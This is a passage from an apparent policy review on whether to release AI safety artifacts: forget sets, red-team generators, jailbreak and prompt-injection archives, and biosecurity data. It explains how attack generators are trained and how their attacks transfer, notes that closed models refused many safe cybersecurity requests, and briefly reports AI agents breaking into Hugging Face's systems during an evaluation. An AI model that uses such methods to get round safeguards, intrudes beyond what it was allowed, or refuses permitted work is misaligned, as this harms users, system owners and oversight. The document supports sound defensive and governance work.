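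Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept ordinary coding tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement over K3. Much of that improvement probably came from general coding practice, and Moonshot could not remove that practice without making the model worse at its main job. The company also started from K3, so the model already had any security knowledge K3 had gained in pretraining. The scores describe the model as released, and a little fine-tuning on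 security tasks may be enough to recover the missing 9.5 points.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot wanted only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argued that open models help organisations find flaws in their own software, especially older systems that get little attention. Removing hacking skill completely would have removed much of that benefit.

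### Forget sets, benchmarks and discarded documents

A well-filtered model contains little harmful knowledge to extract. But to build one, developers have to specify what to remove, and the material they use to do so is the easiest part to misuse. Ordinary training on a forget set teaches a model what unlearning was meant to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues generated their filter's keywords from the WMDP forget set for biology, a collection of 24,453 documents, and later used the same collection to attack the finished models.

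The forget set is gated, so researchers have to register or apply before downloading it. Because the set consists of scientific text, the gate mainly protects the work that went into selecting it. If data is the main obstacle to retraining a filtered model, as O'Brien and colleagues believe, that work is valuable, and releasing the set openly would weaken every model that relied on filtering out the same subject. The gate does not stop someone from assembling a similar collection, for example by using a harm classifier to search for texts.

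Benchmarks carry a smaller risk. WMDP's questions are public, but an attacker would learn little from the answers because they cover only harmless proxy knowledge. The score is more useful to an attacker trying to restore dangerous knowledge that a developer has removed from a model, because a higher score suggests that the attempt is working.

WMDP gives both defenders and attackers a rough measure of a model's hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to the biology questions gives 46% accuracy, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore also used a version without the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Such corrections make it easier for defenders to confirm that the knowledge is missing, but also for attackers to confirm that it has returned.

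Deep Ignorance published its filter code but withheld the documents that the filter removed, "in an abundance of caution". This gives limited protection, because most of the training text came from DCLM, a public collection of web pages. Someone with enough computing power could run the filter on DCLM and recover roughly the same documents. The original run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors, so withholding the documents deters casual users but would not stop a determined, well-funded group.

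The stricter filter also probably discarded a lot of ordinary science, which an attacker would have to search through again. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little, and in the final phase of training, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the keywords had flagged.

Because the team withheld the documents, outsiders cannot check which harmless material the filter removed without repeating the run. The team released filtered and unfiltered models, which an attacker could in principle compare to infer what the filter removed. This would probably recover little exact text, because the unfiltered model was trained on most documents only about once.

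Publishing the code has a clearer benefit, because other developers can use it to filter their own training data. A censor could also use it to remove different documents, but only if they controlled a model's original training.

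## Red-team generators and collections of attacks

Developers test a model's safeguards by attacking it themselves, which is called red teaming. Some attacks are jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others are prompt injections, instructions planted in something an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user. Human testers are inventive but slow, while a red-team generator writes far more attacks. Researchers collect successful attacks from both people and models in attack archives.

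### How a generator learns

The generator writes an input, a target model replies, and a judge scores how badly the reply fails. That score is the generator's reward in reinforcement learning. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to a 2022 paper and rebuilds five versions of it on common code so that others can compare them. In a later version, described in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, a capable model also proposes the generator's goals.

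A generator rewarded only for success tends to find a few attacks that work and repeat them, so developers usually add a reward for variety. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, sort attacks into 120 kinds, by type of harm and style, and use entropy (H) to measure how evenly their archive covers them. A new attack x earns

R_variety(x) = (H(archive with x) − H(archive)) / (largest gain possible from one attack),

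or zero if the gain is negative. Suppose there are only four kinds, and the archive holds 6, 2, 1 and 1 attacks of each. Another attack of either of the rarest kinds earns 1, one of the second kind earns 0.40, and one of the commonest kind earns nothing.

The reward seems to help the attacker succeed against unfamiliar models. MAGIC, an earlier method without the reward, produced an attacker whose success rate against four such models fell from 44% to 14% during the second half of training, while the DACE attacker's rate rose from 63% to 68%. These figures come from single training runs, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

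### Nothing to negate

In DACE, the attacker and a defender train in turn, and the attacker's reward is

R_attacker = −R_defender + bonuses for format and variety.

The developer of a red-team generator has already reversed the sign of the safety objective. Reversing it again would produce a generator that writes inputs the target handles safely, which is no use to a criminal. To misuse a red-team generator, a person only has to run it against a system they want to exploit.

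Changing a red-team generator's goal can also be easy. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write attacks for any goal stated in ordinary language. They started from a model with normal safety training, but it still became an effective attacker.

On the kinds of goal used in training, the generator's attacks succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model before training. On new goals, the trained model succeeded 29% of the time and the untrained model 21%. The generator can be retargeted with one sentence, but on a new goal the untrained model was already nearly as successful. The test may understate the generator's success on new goals, because the software that prepared the prompts changed some of those goals so much that they no longer matched what the checker tested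 for.

### What developers gain

The largest published example is GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it against a varied group of defenders that were learning at the same time. The training used roughly as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

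To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI reused scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the generator found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers found them in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

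How much this improved GPT-5.6 depends on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's injections typed directly into a chat | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and whole areas of use kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

All these attacks come from the generator that helped train the model, so the test probably favours the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the competition, but people had written those against older models. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues tested the model without the additional safeguards it has in normal use.

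Yu and colleagues had similar success with much smaller models. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of five automated attack methods not used in training fell from 55% to 25%. The model still answered 94% of the safe requests in a test of excessive refusal. But the success rate of attacks spread over a whole conversation, which the training had not covered, fell only from 95% to 79%.

Developers can also use a generator to measure progress, if the judge is reliable. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have counted success in incompatible ways. Some count any reply that isn't a refusal, even if it never answers the harmful question. As a result, the same attack can look much stronger in one paper than in another.

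### Attacks that carry over to other models

The model an attacker targets is rarely the one an attack was developed on, so how useful a generator or archive is to attackers depends on transfer, or whether its attacks also work on other models. Yu and colleagues tested transfer with one attack per harmful request. The table shows the success rates of attacks the generator wrote before and after its training.

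| Target | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 86.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.8% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 45.7% |
| DACE's own defender | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 1.9% |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable with the rest because they use a different set of requests and a separate filter blocked some of the requests sent to GPT-5.5. Still, training made the generator more effective against every model except the one trained alongside it. A single attempt rarely worked against the two strongest commercial models.

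A low attack success rate can be misleading, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Over 100 attempts, that chance is 87% if p is 2%, and 5% if p is 0.05%. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never work, but repetition helps. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most of the 19 models tested broke nearly every rule they were supposed to follow within 10 to 100 attempts using attacks from an archive. A company that hosts its own model can at least watch for repeated attempts and block the user.

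Repeated attempts also show why a generator can be more useful than a list of the attacks it has written. Yu and colleagues put their generator inside automated search programs that refine attacks over many attempts. Success rates reached 8–15% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 12–21% on GPT-5.5, between 4 and 11 percentage points higher than with the untrained generator. They argue that if the generator had only memorised one good phrasing, the search would have found something as good without it, and conclude that its advantage is a broader range of starting points.

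In the 2025 competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, while transfer in the other direction was less reliable. An archive of attacks on the most robust models is therefore the riskiest kind to publish. But not every such attack transfers. When Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine models, it learned to tailor its attacks to each one, and many failed against the others.

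### Attacks that stop working

When a company hosts its own model, it can train the model on a new attack and update it for everyone. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6. When Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT models it had not trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

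But old attacks can still work on a new model. The archive from the 2025 competition also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not included in the competition. Old attacks probably lose their value mainly when developers train against them or similar ones.

Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists this among the conditions that make publishing attacks riskier. But people running their own copy gain little from a jailbreak, since they can remove the refusals by fine-tuning or by deleting the refusal direction. A published attack is more dangerous when the attacker is using a model that someone else runs. For example, if a company builds a customer service assistant on an open model, outsiders can only send it inputs, and the attack may keep working until the company replaces the model.

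A generator ages more slowly than an archive because its owner can run it against each new version and train it further.

### What researchers have released

Researchers differ widely in how much of this work they release. Yu and colleagues published their training code and the defender's weights but withheld the attacker's weights. They removed operational details from the public version of their attack archive and require anyone who wants the full version to sign an agreement not to misuse it. These limits protect the archive better than the generator, because a skilled group could use the public code to train a similar attacker on one server with eight high-end graphics processors, the equipment Yu and colleagues used.

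Zheng and colleagues published code for all five methods in RedRFT. On a conference checklist that asks about safeguards, they answered that there was "no high risk of misuse" because the methods were already public. It is reasonable to argue that the code doesn't add much to what attackers can already do, but their experiments provide little evidence for this. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019, as both attacker and target, on a single consumer graphics card. Their code saves work for anyone who wants to repeat the training with a stronger model, which they did not test.

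OpenAI has kept GPT-Red entirely internal so that its attack skills do not reach people who would misuse them. One of its creators, Chris Choquette-Choo, says in The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* that training such an attacker would not be easy for anyone. If so, withholding the weights hinders misuse much more than it does for DACE, because few organisations could afford to repeat the training.

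Dziemian and colleagues released their archive of human attacks in tiers. Their competition drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The table shows what each group of recipients received.

| Recipient | Material |
|---|---|
| The public | The test environment, and 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on no closed model |
| AI companies that took part | Successful and failed attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
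| UK and US government AI institutes | The full data |
| Anyone who asks | An evaluation on the full benchmark |

The choice of the 95 attacks draws directly on the evidence on transfer. This choice protects the closed models better than it protects Qwen's users, who still face attacks known to work.

Some groups release more than this. *REPRO* (2026) provides code for generating attacks on models of the user's choice, arguing that simpler automated methods are already widely available. JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, publishes its attack prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends this by arguing that developers can use the prompts as training data. *AutoRed* (2025) offers an attack dataset but removes the most sensitive material and requires users to accept a responsible-use policy.

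### Secrecy and small defenders

The main argument for openness is that withholding attacks mostly hurts defenders with few resources. OpenAI can build GPT-Red, and a determined attacker can collect jailbreaks from the internet or train a generator. A small company that deploys someone else's model may be able to do neither, and it cannot test its system against attacks it has never seen. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could be misused but believe that access to such tools helps developers more than it harms them. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) warns that relying on secrecy leaves practitioners unprepared for new threats.

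Even so, that paper redacts the details of its attack and makes them available only on request to trusted parties the attack might affect. *ADVERSA* (2026) explains such caution more fully. Exact prompts could help attackers immediately, whereas most researchers need only a description of the general weakness. Those who need the prompts to replicate the study can request them.

This reply is strong for readers who want to understand a weakness, but weaker for a small developer who wants to fix one. A request for access to the attacks can take time, and an individual researcher who receives one may have no good way to check who is asking. The developer may also need thousands of varied attacks to train on, which a general description does not provide.

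Small defenders can get some of the benefit without access to the attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues evaluate a model on request, its developer learns how vulnerable it is without receiving the archive. Yu and colleagues' public defender gives anyone a model that has already trained against their attacker. Neither option is enough for a company that needs to harden its own model. Access to a generator or a large archive would help that company considerably, but it would have to show someone that it could be trusted with that access.

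## Deciding what to publish, restrict or withhold

Anyone who holds a red-team generator has to decide whether to give a small company a copy, and people who build other safety artifacts face similar decisions. Six considerations settle most of these decisions: how much the artifact adds to what an attacker can already do, how severe the harm could be, whether the artifact supplies knowledge or only a direction, how easily an attacker could rebuild it, whether anyone can fix the weakness after release, and what defenders lose without it.

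### Six tests

Researchers can measure marginal uplift by setting the same task with and without the artifact. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to cause damage or gain unauthorised access. In one condition the agents also received a demonstration that the flaw was real. Security experts had graded each demonstration from 1 to 4, with 4 meaning that almost no work remained to turn it into a weapon.

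| Grade of demonstration | Model | Successes without it | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 3 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 11 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 27 | 26 of 27 |
| 4 | MiMo V2.6 Pro | 21 of 27 | 26 of 27 |

MiMo usually succeeded without a grade 4 demonstration, even though such demonstrations look extremely dangerous. Someone who judged the demonstrations only by their content would have overestimated how much they helped that model. However, the success counts leave out some of the benefit, because the agents needed far less computation with a grade 3 or 4 demonstration.

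The severity of possible harm can differ widely between artifacts of the same kind. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lists factors to consider, including the scale of the harm, whether it is reversible, whether the content has any lawful use, and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials. A classifier for toxic comments could help many people do a little harm, whereas the toxicity predictor in the MegaSyn experiment could contribute to a chemical weapon.

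A model can learn new information from the documents in the WMDP forget set for biology, whereas a refusal direction only brings out what a particular model already knows. The direction's danger therefore depends almost entirely on that model, so the important decision is whether to release the model's weights.

Some artifacts are also harder to rebuild than others. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) justifies releasing its models, the largest with 1 billion parameters, on the grounds that anyone with enough compute could train them from public materials. That is convincing for small models, but most people lack the compute to train expensive ones. Among safety artifacts, a refusal direction takes very little compute to recalculate, DACE's attacker needs one powerful server, and WMDP would be much more expensive to replace.

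How long a restriction has to last depends on whether the weakness can be fixed. Publishing a jailbreak for a hosted chatbot does less harm once the company has trained the model against it, but developers can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

Keeping a failure secret can seriously harm defenders. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when developers compress a model to run on cheaper hardware. Anyone who relies on unlearning to certify a model as safe needs to know this. The paper describes the failure and proposes a more durable method, but offers no tools for recovering the removed knowledge.

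Developers should begin with the first and fourth tests. If an artifact gives attackers almost nothing new, or they can rebuild it in an afternoon, withholding it protects nobody and hinders defenders. The more severe the potential harm, the surer a developer should be that one of these conditions holds before using it to justify publication.

### Between open and closed

Hosted access lets people use an artifact without receiving a copy. For example, companies that make DNA to order check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, and the list itself could guide someone who wanted to cause harm. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019. It compares the order with the list while both are encrypted, so customers' designs stay private and nobody can extract the list. The list is much better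 protected than Stable Diffusion's filter was, but the operator still has to watch for people who submit orders only to test guesses about what is on it.

Hosting doesn't have to be expensive for users. SecureDNA is free, and *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that free screening could make governments more willing to regulate DNA synthesis, because their own companies would not be at a disadvantage.

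Gated access gives each approved applicant a copy of the artifact, and a leak by any one of them can make it permanently public. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for ten recipients and 40% for fifty. Gated access is therefore most useful when the artifact loses its value to attackers over time, or when a leak would be bad but not catastrophic.

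A sanitised version removes the most harmful details. In the study of identically trained models, the researchers left out the models' replies to jailbreaks and identified each prompt by number and source. Other researchers lose little, because they can look up the prompts in the original benchmarks. Withholding code may protect less than it seems to. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) warns that its diagnostic traces may reveal what a model knows. Its code is not public, but the paper gives the algorithm and settings a skilled reader would need to reproduce the method.

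Researchers can also publish only aggregate results, or delay release until defenders have prepared. These arrangements are often most useful in combination.

### Tiered access to protein data

A study of AI-designed proteins combined delayed publication with gated access. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that AI software could redesign dangerous proteins in ways that DNA screening tools did not reliably detect. The project began in late 2023. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers spent ten months working confidentially with partners on testing methods and fixes, and disclosed the weakness only after the fixes were in wide use.

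The researchers consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to publish, and the advice conflicted. Some wanted everything released so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some urged restraint. The researchers decided to sort the data and code into tiers by hazard and entrust them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation.

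Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign agreements with confidentiality terms. The arrangement lets IBBIS declassify material when the risk falls, and lets another organisation take over if IBBIS closes. According to Microsoft, an endowment pays for the programme. Many gated datasets lack such provisions, and when access depends on one researcher answering email, requests can easily go unanswered, which in effect withholds the data.

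In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) later found the updated tools effective against widely used protein design software, though they expect better design software to weaken that protection. They restricted access to their new data in the same way. Their findings are good evidence that the fixes work but little evidence that the access restrictions do, because neither publication reports how many people applied, how many the committee refused or whether anyone leaked the data.

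The circumstances were also unusually favourable. A few organisations supplied the screening tools and could update them, and the researchers could contact those organisations privately. None of these conditions holds for a jailbreak that works on a widely copied open-weight model.

The idea is spreading to the design software itself. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal to base access to biological AI tools on each tool's risk, made by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. The same approach would suit tools that predict how toxic a molecule is.

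### Giving defenders a head start

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyses delayed release as a mathematical game in which an AI company chooses how long defenders can use a new model before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a software flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, while attackers have to find the flaw and write an exploit. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the expected time for a whole sequence of steps is Σ 1/κᵢ.

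The researchers estimated these probabilities for several models. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, they were 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. For its predecessor in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, they were 0.22, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.29. Shipping a finished patch takes one week. These figures give the following average times:

| Who has the newer model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
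|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the newer model to both sides speeds both up but increases the attackers' lead from 1.5 to 3.1 weeks. Defenders finish first only if they alone have it. The full game also includes attackers who work backwards from a shipped patch and users who install patches slowly. For Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders in that game was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Across four successive model releases, a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the estimated probabilities.

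The 24-week figure deserves little weight. The probabilities came from five simulated experts, all running on the same language model. The researchers also set the penalty for delay within a range where they already knew an intermediate head start would be best, so that result is partly built in. The comparison between a shared advantage and an exclusive one is more persuasive, because it depends mainly on defenders having more steps to complete. There is also a real precedent for a head start, as Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

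The result applies fairly directly to red-team generators, since developers can use one to find weaknesses and retrain their models. A head start helps much less when an artifact reveals a weakness no one can patch. The head start also lasts only until attackers build something equivalent, so it might be short for a generator that takes as few resources to build as DACE's.

### Two restricted releases

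In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to decide what to release from its jailbreak tests. It had tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in their original form and then rewritten using known jailbreak methods. Jailbreaks raised the average rate of unsafe replies from 11.1% to 18.7%. MLCommons treated every disclosure as irreversible and assessed each item, including the results, by the worst harm it could realistically cause.

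| Published | Available only to authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and loss of safety under attack | Each model's results by type of harm or attack |
| Results by type of harm and of attack, combined across models | The specific attacks, the rewritten prompts and the code |
| The automated judge's scoring rules and error rates | The judge's component models, prompts and thresholds |

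MLCommons gave indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation equally close scrutiny, but takes a different approach to publishing results for each. For weapons, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results combined across models. For child sexual exploitation, it plans to publish each model's results in future, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse would find them valuable.

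Doubt about accuracy was another reason for withholding results. At a member organisation's suggestion, MLCommons decided to publish each model's results by type of harm only when it could include margins of error. The first version used only 24 original requests per type of harm, and its automated judge made more errors than intended.

The argument for withholding the attacks is less straightforward. They came from published research, practitioners and community submissions, so each one probably adds little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. But an attacker would gain a tested selection and the code to apply it. MLCommons also has a reason unrelated to misuse, since developers could train on public prompts and improve their scores without making their models safer.

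*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* also states that verification should rely on independent review. Authorised auditors and researchers can access the full evidence, but the only review of the attack code that the paper mentions was by an MLCommons member organisation. An assessment by someone unconnected to MLCommons would make the published results easier to trust.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had a stronger case for secrecy in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* because some of their test material concerned real, unpatched flaws. They had AI agents attack and repair software in five private environments. The agents scored higher at attack in three environments and at repair in the other two.

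Heldt and colleagues reported the real flaws privately to those responsible for the software. They withheld the targets, exploit instructions, patches and agents' logs, and replaced the names of the weakness types with anonymous labels. They published anonymised outcomes and analysis scripts, so anyone can recompute the tables but not check whether the tests were fair or the scores correct. They acknowledge that the restrictions limit independent replication, and they invite researchers to request access.

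Some of this secrecy can end once users have installed a patch, because the flaw is then less dangerous. But the researchers also want to keep the tasks away from future models, which could otherwise recall a published solution instead of working one out, and that reason for secrecy may never expire.

The study also weakens the argument for giving defenders a head start, because early access helps them only if their patches also stop other exploits. After defenders had stopped the first exploit, another tested exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test periods, some of which covered unfinished repairs.

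### What conference checklists record

Most researchers have no release committee, and the main record of their decision may be a conference checklist. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as language models, image generators and datasets collected from the internet. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and give a short reason. According to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), organisers will reject a paper without a checklist, but generally won't reject one for answering "no" or "not applicable".

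*JailBound* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, answers "yes". Its code and overall results are public, but the attack records, prompts and trained models are not. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) answers "no", though it admits that its methods can induce harmful behaviour and that using existing open models does not remove the risk. Agnihotri and colleagues, who studied the removal of refusals, also answered "no", adding, "Work is open-source and we are not the police."

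Papers on reward models and unlearning often answer "not applicable". *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) says only that it poses no such risks. *RA²* (2026), a paper on unlearning, says it releases no high-risk models or new datasets, and *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) says it releases only code. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) releases a synthetic preference dataset and a set of reward directions, and its checklist notes that neither is a language model or scraped data.

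These answers may well be right about the size of the risk, but several are based on the type of file being released and leave out what someone could do by reversing it. The question's wording encourages this, because its examples do not resemble code, vectors or small scoring tools. Asking authors what an attacker could gain by reversing or retargeting their work would be more informative.

A larger study also suggests that many researchers give these questions little thought. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers to a different checklist, used at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. They found that 53% of authors dismissed potential risks and that 44.9% of the explanations for answering "no" were poor, often brief or empty. The 53% figure probably overstates the neglect, since some language research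 does carry little risk. The analysis was possible because the organisers began publishing completed checklists with that conference, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

Researchers who recognise a risk do not always act on it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents for hacking, half of which released code or prompts. Of those that did, 70% acknowledged that the work could be misused, compared with 44% of the rest. But only four papers in each group reported specific countermeasures, such as restricting access or notifying the people affected.

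Checklists also depend on honesty. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) observes that a person who invented results could tick every box, so a checklist verifies what researchers intended rather than what they did. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more accountable process, in which the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert would decide together what to withhold. They would sign a public record of the kinds of material withheld and when they would reconsider, and others could contest the decision. This would help prevent temporary secrecy from becoming permanent by default, though small research groups might struggle to find reviewers.

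Submissions to the NeurIPS evaluations and datasets track must now include machine-readable information about a dataset's origins, limits and intended use (NeurIPS, 2026). The information helps careful users avoid mistakes but does nothing to stop someone who intends harm.

### The arguments for openness and restriction

The scientific case for openness is that outsiders need the artifacts to check safety claims. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) that the field's most important claims are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, an outsider checking a claim that preference training reduced toxic replies by 80% would need the reward model and the evaluation software, which developers almost never release.

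One proposal accepts that some artifacts should stay private but puts those who want secrecy at a disadvantage. Evidence would normally be public. If publication were too dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine it instead. If even that were impossible, the researchers could still describe their findings but could not use them to argue that a model was safe enough to release. This seems reasonable, because a company that can't show anyone its evidence is asking for a great deal of trust.

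Defenders can also keep using open tools when a company's restrictions block their work. Saebo and colleagues found that five of the seven closed models they tested refused every risky cybersecurity request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its response after leading closed models refused to help with essential defensive work. A business that depends on a hosted harm classifier could similarly be left without a tool it needs if the provider withdrew access.

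Openness also limits the power of whoever controls alignment methods. If only large companies and governments had good classifiers and preference data, they could repurpose them for censorship, and outsiders would be less likely to notice or build alternatives.

One reason to restrict a tool is that its developer can relax the restriction later but cannot recall an open release. Attackers also need to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attack. In Heldt and colleagues' experiment, attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which defenders had first submitted changes to the software. The result overstates attackers' usual advantage, because they could read each patch and also won whenever a patch broke the program. Still, it is a reason not to assume that defenders will benefit as much as attackers from a shared tool.

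Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some alignment findings only with groups that are working to reduce risks from AI, perhaps with the help of national AI safety institutes. This could limit who learns about specific attacks without withholding them from everyone. It would also give those institutes considerable influence over who can do the research, so they would need clear criteria and a way for researchers to appeal decisions.

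An essay on the forum LessWrong, *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, raises the further concern that models trained on published safety research could learn how auditors detect misbehaviour. The mechanism is plausible, but the essay does not test it. Developers could remove such research from their training data, which would hinder other researchers much less than keeping it secret.

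Restriction becomes less useful as open models improve. The three open-weight models in Saebo and colleagues' tests rarely refused, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks for which the researchers could verify success. For someone with access to such a model, a tool for removing refusals adds little. Specialist data and tested attacks may still add a lot, so there is a stronger case for restricting them.

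### A grade for each artifact

The grades below come from applying the six tests to artifacts as researchers usually make them today. "Withhold" means publishing no more than general findings. The grades are judgements based on incomplete evidence, and a particular artifact may deserve a different grade.

| Artifact | Grade | Main reason | Evidence that would change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | Publish | Low scores mix harm with junk, and an attacker can use an ordinary language model as a judge | Reversed training that produces more usable harm than such a judge does: gate |
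| Preference dataset or constitution | Publish | A model can label replies using a few written principles | Rejected replies that contain accurate specialist instructions: gate |
| Harm classifier for ordinary text | Publish | Small developers need filters, and readers can recognise most harmful text themselves | Much better detection of rare technical hazards than ordinary models offer: host |
| Toxicity predictor for molecules | Host | Few people can judge a molecule by looking at it, and the worst outcome is severe | Evidence that its most extreme predictions are mostly errors, or that public data yields an equally good predictor: publish |
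| Refusal direction | Publish | Anyone with the weights can compute it, and defences depend on studying it | A published direction that works far better than one a novice could compute: gate |
| Model trained on filtered data | Publish | It lacks much of the dangerous knowledge that an unfiltered model would have | A cheap way to restore the knowledge in a highly capable model: host |
| Model updated to unlearn private data | Host, without output probabilities | People who kept the earlier version could compare the two | Failure of these attacks on models trained at normal scale: publish |
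| Forget set or documents removed by a filter | Gate | It supplies knowledge, and selecting the material is expensive | Easy reconstruction with public tools: publish. Large gains in dangerous ability from a small sample: withhold |
| Small red-team generator | Gate | Small developers need it, but it also works on models it was not trained against | Little advantage over an untrained model: publish |
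| Red-team generator from a leading AI company | Host | It is expensive to rebuild and can find new attacks on updated models | Equally strong generators in wide circulation: gate |
| Working attacks on unpatched systems | Withhold, except from those who can fix them | One attack may be enough, and most defenders cannot yet respond | A tested patch that most users have installed: publish |
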